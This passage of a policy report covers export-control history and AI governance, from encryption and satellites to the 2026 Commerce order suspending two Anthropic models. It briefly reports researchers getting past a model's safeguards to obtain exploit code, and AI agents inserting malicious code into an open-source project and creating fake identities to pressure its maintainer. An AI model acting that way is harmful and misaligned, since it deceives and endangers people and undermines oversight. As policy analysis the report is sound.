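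His answer was only partly consistent with the earlier warnings. The reviews preserved the NSA's knowledge of the products but not its access to the messages. At the same briefing, Attorney General Janet Reno said more directly that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. The administration asked Congress for money for an FBI centre to deal with encrypted evidence, and Hamre said his department would need significant investment in new tools.

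The agencies evidently found some ways around commercial encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, to weaken or bypass it. That spending suggests that the agencies had lost some of their access to information, but not all of it. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much information they failed to collect, or how much of it they would have missed anyway.

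### Weak keys fifteen years later

The 1992 compromise had also set a 512-bit limit on the keys that programs use to exchange other keys. These keys are longer than the ones they protect because attackers can break them by methods much faster than trying every possible key. Developers of web software added an "export" mode that used the weak 512-bit keys, and many left it in place after the rules changed.

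In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that let someone who could intercept a connection trick a modern browser and a website into using the old export mode. The attacker could then break the 512-bit key in about seven hours with about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site.

Two months later researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on another method of exchanging keys. Because so many websites relied on the same few numbers, an attacker could do a week of calculation once and then break each connection in about a minute. Roughly 7% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

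Officials did not consider either attack when they weighed sales against intelligence in the 1990s. The government had limited the strength of encryption sold to foreigners, and a generation later that limit was still exposing Americans on American websites. A control that makes companies build a deliberately weak version of a product can do harm long after the control ends, because the weakness remains until somebody removes it.

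### Satellites and the Chinese rockets

In 1996 the US government moved the last commercial communications satellites from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. In February that year, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after take-off. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, helped review the accident, and their findings reached China without the State Department's permission.

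A Pentagon assessment in 1997 concluded that this help had harmed national security, because China could use the same knowledge to make its nuclear missiles more reliable. The story caused a political scandal when it became public in 1998. That October, Congress ordered commercial satellites and their parts back onto the Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999. In May 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. Hamre cited the committee in July as a reason for caution about encryption.

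Congress's remedy didn't fit the offence very well. American companies already needed permission to advise China about rockets, and the companies that gave this advice later paid large penalties for it. But Congress restricted the satellites themselves, including those sold to allies. It also wrote their classification into law, so no president could reverse it without another act of Congress.

American manufacturers then lost market share. One widely quoted estimate shows their share of the world market falling from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, while another shows it falling from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008. The estimates differ so much partly because people count different things. Customers order only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a single order can change a country's share by about five percentage points.

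The decline also had other causes. Demand for satellites fell sharply after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, blamed the controls for $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a government survey published in 2007, companies blamed the controls for about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales over four years, or roughly $600 million a year. The lower figure is still substantial, though the companies that reported it had an interest in blaming the controls.

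The most persuasive evidence that the controls had an effect is that customers could buy a foreign alternative to American satellites. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space offered satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. Thales dropped the product in 2013 after learning that an American supplier had wrongly described some parts as uncontrolled, which meant the satellites were less independent of American industry than the company had believed.

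In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites, and less capable imaging satellites, could leave the Munitions List without harming national security. Defense officials expected to lose little, unlike the intelligence officials who had dealt with encryption. They argued that the broad controls were hurting manufacturers the armed forces relied on. Congress gave the president back his authority in January 2013, and most of the items returned to Commerce Department control in 2014, though sales to China remained forbidden.

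### The wording of the "intrusion software" rule

Around 2011, journalists and activists found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In response, the roughly 40 countries that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their shared control list in December 2013.

The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They restricted products for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

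Spyware fits this description, but so do tools that companies use to test their own defences. The rule could also cover a researcher's explanation of how to attack a newly found flaw. Sending that explanation to a software maker in another country might require a licence. Under American rules, discussing it with a foreign colleague in the same office might also require one.

In May 2015, the Commerce Department proposed adopting the rule. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate attacks on phones so that manufacturers can fix the flaws. Waiting weeks for a licence is a nuisance for a satellite company, but defenders may have only hours to respond to an attack.

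Commerce abandoned its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate, with security researchers in its delegation. The members couldn't agree on the main changes in 2016 but reached agreement in December 2017. The amended rule exempts knowledge that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. It still covers products for creating or delivering intrusion software, but it excludes ordinary updates and narrows "operating or communicating with" such software to "command and control". The United States didn't put its version into effect until 2022.

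The European Union had adopted the original wording by 2015, but the results against the intended targets were disappointing. Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the companies whose sales had prompted the rule, a general licence covering many countries and didn't revoke it until 2016. Better wording can avoid restricting defenders, but governments can still choose to license spyware companies.

The amendment relied on the purpose for which people share knowledge, because a description of what the software does could not distinguish attackers from defenders. AI systems that find software flaws raise the same problem.

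### Why the outcomes differed

| | Encryption | Satellites | Intrusion software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses objecting | Much of the computer industry | A few manufacturers and their suppliers | Security companies and large software firms |
| Foreign supply | Many products, but few built into popular software | Strong European manufacturers | The same rule applied in about 40 countries |
| Courts | A ruling against the government, later withdrawn | No decisive ruling | No decisive ruling |
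| Triggering scandal | None | Help with Chinese rockets | Spyware used against dissidents |
| Definition | Exact, but didn't separate civilian from military use | Very broad | Covered attackers and defenders alike |

Commercial pressure mattered in every case, but it can't explain the results by itself. Satellite manufacturers used their influence to get their products moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, but lost that advantage within three years because of the scandal. The computer industry lobbied against the encryption controls for most of a decade before it won.

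People cited the availability of foreign products as a reason to loosen controls more often than it decided the outcome. Foreign encryption was easy to find in 1996, but the main loosening of encryption controls came only in 2000. European satellite makers were serious competitors well before Congress moved to loosen satellite controls in 2012. In both cases, officials who wanted to keep the controls could say that the foreign products were inferior, and they were often right.

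Even an exactly defined control could become outdated. Anyone could check whether an encryption key had 40 bits, but faster computers soon made that limit meaningless. The vague wording of the intrusion-software rule did more immediate damage, but it also gave opponents a specific fault to correct, which may be why the members could fix the rule in four years without abandoning it.

The successful relaxations all had support from people responsible for security. The Defense Department wanted strong encryption for its own networks and, later, healthy satellite manufacturers. Security researchers could show that the intrusion-software rule would leave computers less safe. Commercial interests gave governments a reason to reconsider, but the controls changed once security officials could say that the controls themselves were a danger. An industry that wants to be free of a control will therefore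 try to present its product as essential to national security, whether or not it is.

The legal form of a control largely determined how long it lasted. The administration changed the encryption rules almost every year from 1996 to 2000 because it could do so by regulation, and Hamre had opposed the SAFE Act partly to keep that flexibility. Congress had removed the same flexibility for satellites, and the restrictions lasted 15 years. A legislature that acts after an AI accident would also have to choose between writing controls into law and leaving them to regulation. A control written into law would be harder for companies to weaken, but also harder to correct if lawmakers had restricted the wrong thing.

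## Do governments promote the capabilities they list as risks?

The United States, the European Union, Britain and China all have plans to speed up science with AI, and all have published accounts of AI's risks. The same capabilities often appear in both. Plans for AI in chemistry or medicine overlap mainly with the risk of weapons, while plans for research on AI itself overlap with the risk of losing control of AI.

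### The United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) forecasts "nearly limitless potential in biology" from AI and, in the same paragraph, warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It proposes making federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This guards the physical step between a design and a pathogen without slowing the AI, which is sensible if the screening works. But the government missed its August 2025 deadline for updating the screening rules, while it launched a national programme within four months to follow the plan's advice on AI-enabled science.

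President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November with an order published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to train scientific models on federal data and to build AI agents that can test hypotheses and "automate research workflows". The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

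Most of this is AI for science in general. The order's six priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors, but not AI. Better chips would still speed up AI research, and the order also promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Its safeguards cover classified data, cybersecurity and the vetting of outside users. The Energy Secretary's required annual report covers six subjects, from computing resources to commercial partnerships, but not the danger posed by the agents or their discoveries.

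The Action Plan promotes AI research more directly, recommending federal investment in "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". Its section on national security risks from the most powerful models lists cyberattacks and weapons, but not automated AI research. The White House also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, largely because the armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict. Someone who fears losing control of AI would want the same research, so promoting AI doesn't always conflict with making it safe.

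The plan asks the Commerce Department both to promote American AI abroad and to guard against AI's risks. It tells the department to gather companies' proposals for exporting packages of American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and Trump ordered the department to set up this programme the same month. The plan also tells the department to write tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and to lead the government's testing of advanced models for dangers.

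### The European Union

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) explicitly separates the two kinds of promotion. The Commission gives a new virtual institute, RAISE, two objectives: "AI in science", the use of AI across disciplines, and "science for AI", research to improve AI. It put €108 million into a pilot and wants to double its yearly research spending on AI. It also plans to fund automated laboratories and a network of "Frontier AI Labs", and to support systems beyond the current state of the art. It considers this urgent partly because Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States.

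In July 2025, three months before that strategy, the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to automate AI research and development" and a model's ability to improve itself.

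The four risks that the code specifies for every developer to consider are weapons, large-scale cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Automated research isn't a separate item, but the section on loss of control mentions AI "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A company whose AI doubled the pace of research while still following instructions would have to consider what that might lead to, but the code sets no limit on the pace. Each company defines how much risk is acceptable.

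Under "Science for AI", the Commission is mostly paying for people, data and computers, so AI doesn't have to do the science itself. But the Commission also wants AI to automate laboratory work and researchers from the two programmes to work closely together, so techniques are likely to spread between them. The AI Act also exempts models that people develop and use solely for scientific research, which is reasonable for a model that studies earthquakes but less so for one that designs other models.

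### Britain

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) directs up to £137 million towards AI for science. It describes a robotic chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human intervention. The government wants more laboratories like this, along with "AI scientist" systems that work from hypothesis to result. It also promises a framework for using them safely that will consider biological security. The five priority fields are engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technologies, so the strategy is about science in general, not AI research.

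The government's own AI Security Institute studies the risks of much the same abilities. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists "Dual-use Science" as one of six risk areas, defined as the risks from AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, while noting that such systems have beneficial uses. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. A high score would be a warning for the institute, even though it would also be progress towards the science strategy's goals. The institute doesn't publish the details of its dual-use work in the agenda, which is prudent but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the strategy reflects its warnings.

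Britain has also put public money into more ambitious AI. The state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million in Ineffable Intelligence, which the bank describes as an "AI superintelligence company". That is under 2% of a $1.1 billion funding round, though the government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested. According to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the company is building AI that can learn for itself. Such a system is closer to the feared capability than a robotic chemist is, though it wouldn't necessarily do AI research. Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute paid for a 2024 Epoch AI study of what researchers expect from the automation of AI research.

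### China

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Science is the first of its six areas of action. The plan promotes AI models for scientific discovery, and separately supports basic research on AI, including new model designs.

In September, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also says that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence is possible, and that systems might then acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The framework doesn't bind companies, whereas the AI Plus initiative sets targets with deadlines that local officials have reason to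 meet.

### Which plans promote automated AI research?

| | AI for science in general | Research on AI itself | Automated AI research as a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through the Genesis Mission | Yes, through funding for new approaches | Not named in the Action Plan's section on frontier risks |
| European Union | Yes, as "AI in science" | Yes, as "science for AI" | Named as a source of risk, mainly under loss of control |
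| Britain | Yes, through autonomous laboratories and "AI scientists" | Not a priority field, but the state has invested in Ineffable Intelligence | Studied with public money, but not a separate risk area |
| China | Yes, as the first area of AI Plus | Yes, including new model designs | Not named, though the framework warns of sudden leaps |

Unlike OpenAI, none of these governments has made building an automated AI researcher a stated goal. The clearest overlap is in biology, where all four promote AI that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Promoting this AI doesn't commit them to allowing its harmful uses, and they can partly manage the danger by restricting materials and screening customers.

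Governments as well as companies help to automate AI research when they pay for general-purpose research agents, whether or not AI is on their list of priority fields. An agent that can form a hypothesis, write the code for an experiment and analyse the result can do so in machine learning as well as in chemistry. AI research may even be easier to automate, because the agent doesn't need a robot to run the experiment.

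### Selling chips to China

The United States has had to choose between promoting and restricting sales of advanced chips, because each sale to China helps both an American company and a rival's AI industry.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and the rest faced limits. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would withdraw it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

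Policy on chip sales to China also changed quickly. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it agreed to allow sales, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

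The Commerce Department turned the December decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials would consider applications for chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The rule set a ceiling of 21,000 for processing performance. The H20 scores about 2,400 on this measure, the H200 about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X about 20,900. The ceiling was therefore just above an existing product, as the 1999 supercomputer limits had been just above expected servers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still scored above the ceiling.

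For any given chip, exporters could sell China no more than half the volume they had sold to American customers. They also had to send the chips to the United States for independent testing. Bringing the chips into the country let the government collect its share through a 25% import tariff, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The security argument against these sales is that China is short of chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, estimated that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. If a company had sold a hypothetical one million H200s in America, the January rule would let it sell 500,000 in China, two and a half times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's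 output. Chips also determine how many AI agents a company can run, so if automated research is the danger, selling chips to a rival lets it run more artificial researchers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. A lost market can be hard to win back because developers get used to one company's software.

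This argument is strongest where Huawei could actually replace Nvidia, and Kessler's estimate suggests it couldn't yet do so at scale. It also holds only if China lets its companies keep relying on American chips. After Washington allowed sales of the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. If Beijing reserves part of the market for Huawei, Chinese companies will buy American chips mainly for work that Huawei's can't do well. Those sales would help China's AI more than other chip sales would, while doing less to hold Huawei back.

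The revenue share gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. The government would collect $2.5 billion on $10 billion of H200 sales. The payment might be defensible as a price for the added risk, but only if someone had estimated that risk. Trump said he asked Nvidia for 20% on the H20 and settled for 15%, which suggests that the rate came from bargaining rather than a risk estimate.

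### Bills to limit speed or ban self-improvement

Some members of Congress want to restrict the capability itself, but none of their main proposals had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a company would make three years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace in that time. A speed limit would also need a more precise measure of progress, since METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times.

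Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement is suited to preventing misuse by customers, but a company can automate its research with a model it never releases. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards.

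In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason reported in November that Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Its drafters would have to specify how much human work distinguishes a researcher with good tools from an AI that builds its successor. Any of these bills not passed before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

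### Who decides when the aims conflict?

The United States has a formal procedure for disputes over export licences. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review applications, and a department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president. Trump settled the largest chip decisions himself, after talks with Huang. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

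In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology both promotes AI capabilities, through the science strategy it published, and studies their risks, through the AI Security Institute. The institute can still publish bad news. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that it disclosed how agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. This is encouraging, but the disclosure embarrassed two American companies, not a programme of the institute's own department. The institute also has no power to stop a project, since regulation is left to existing regulators, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

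The European Commission's AI Office both enforces the rules on general-purpose AI and supports AI innovation. In China, the economic planning commission coordinates AI Plus and the internet regulator guides the safety framework, but both bodies are under the Communist Party's leadership.

American nuclear policy is the best-known attempt to separate promoting a technology from regulating it. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1965 its staff found that the worst possible reactor accident could be far deadlier than an earlier study had estimated, and the AEC withheld the findings from the public until 1973. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

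The split didn't change the regulators' habits at once, partly because many of them had come from the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The NRC then strengthened its inspections, and plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. The United States hasn't had a reactor accident as serious since. The split probably helped, because the NRC could demand expensive repairs without having to promote reactor sales, but the accident seems to have changed the NRC's behaviour more than the split did.

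Critics reply that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power gets the blame for accidents but not for power stations that nobody builds. For decades, American utilities ordered no reactors that they went on to complete. The NRC isn't solely responsible, since orders had already collapsed in the 1970s as electricity demand grew more slowly and interest rates rose. But the criticism has influenced policy. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in May 2025 Trump ordered it to consider the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

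The United States has an agency that promotes AI but no separate regulator for it. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional side, runs the Genesis Mission. The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals would all put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. That would save time, because Commerce already employs model testers and export-control officials. But it would recreate the AEC's conflict between promotion and regulation in a department that has to promote American AI abroad. Commerce already gave its testing centre both kinds of task in June 2025, when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess dangerous capabilities and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

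A regulator outside Commerce would take longer to staff, and the president would still appoint its leaders. But it would have to raise its objections with another agency instead of settling them inside one department, so Congress and the public would be more likely to learn of the disagreement. The revenue share is also a concern, given the history of offshore oil regulation. Until 2010, one American agency collected the government's income from drilling and policed its safety, and the government broke it up only after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people.

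## What happened when the United States used export controls on AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. No American law required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In an executive order signed ten days earlier, President Trump had explicitly declined to create such a requirement.

### The June order

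Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

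The White House had postponed signing the order in May over concerns about American competitiveness. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also promotes the ability the test is meant to detect. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and other operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

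### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says he required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

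Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report published by iTnews. But he didn't explain how he reached that conclusion. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, that it had received only verbal evidence.

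### What Amazon's researchers had found

The capability at issue was finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor, recounts the version given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

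Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could reproduce the demonstration of the attack. They included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon could have checked it by running the same tests. The government's best argument is that if a simple request could get past the safeguards, a cleverer one might reach the abilities behind them, even if the demonstration itself wasn't dangerous. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, so a user could get slightly past them and still be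 far from anything dangerous. No tester had found a technique that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, though that doesn't prove none existed.

The government hasn't published an assessment that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted and their replacements, and found them extraordinarily strong. But Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried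 out the June order.

### How export law could reach an online service

American export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

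The Biden administration's January 2025 diffusion rule extended export controls to the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power needs to run a copy. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Lutnick had to rely on two more general powers, one that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and another that covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

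Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Controlled item | People affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | The weights stay on the company's servers, so ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, not particular answers |
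| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long held that remote use of software isn't an export |

The letter covered any use of the models, and that part has the weakest legal basis of the three. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought Commerce didn't already have that power.

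Commerce could answer that using a model can reveal the technology behind it. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this answer is unconvincing, because people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

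Lutnick's letter was also much broader than the danger it described. The power to stop exports to military intelligence users applies to a short list of countries, but the letter shut out Canadians as well as Russians. In an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the law required for interim controls. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and what would persuade him to restore access. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said the law didn't require one.

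A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It was still asking the court to cancel the directive when Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

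According to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials.

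Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. It presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work, so not all of it was a concession.

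During the 18 days without Fable 5, most customers could use Anthropic's older models, but security teams that relied on Mythos 5 had no equivalent. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of America's allies, and Lutnick's first exemption covered only American organisations. As a result, defenders in allied countries went without the model for longer than American ones, although the action was meant to keep its capabilities from hostile militaries.

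The shutdown came weeks after Anthropic, then valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public, according to Fortune (2026). The company's losses in customers and revenue are unknown.

OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners, the first such request before a model's release. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes the company's view that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

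### Is it licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to licensing, he wrote, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to a president doing so in secret and without Congress's authority, because the president could then hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

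Both the administration's opponents and more market-minded analysts have made this complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

The administration says its framework is voluntary, and the June order supports that. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But when a member asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. Companies that watched Anthropic lose its newest products for 18 days have strong reason to take his reply seriously.

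Conner is therefore right that the government now has much of the power of a licensing authority. But "licensing" is too generous a word in one respect, because an applicant for a licence normally knows what it has to show and can challenge a refusal. Anthropic learned what would satisfy the government through more than two weeks of negotiation.

The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI less than two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation. However, OpenAI received a request before it released its model, while Anthropic received an order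 after release.

### The unpublished framework

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

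Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

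Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps a developer must follow. Semafor found that people in the industry worried that companies that weren't briefed wouldn't volunteer for reviews they knew so little about.

### Judged by the standards of earlier controls

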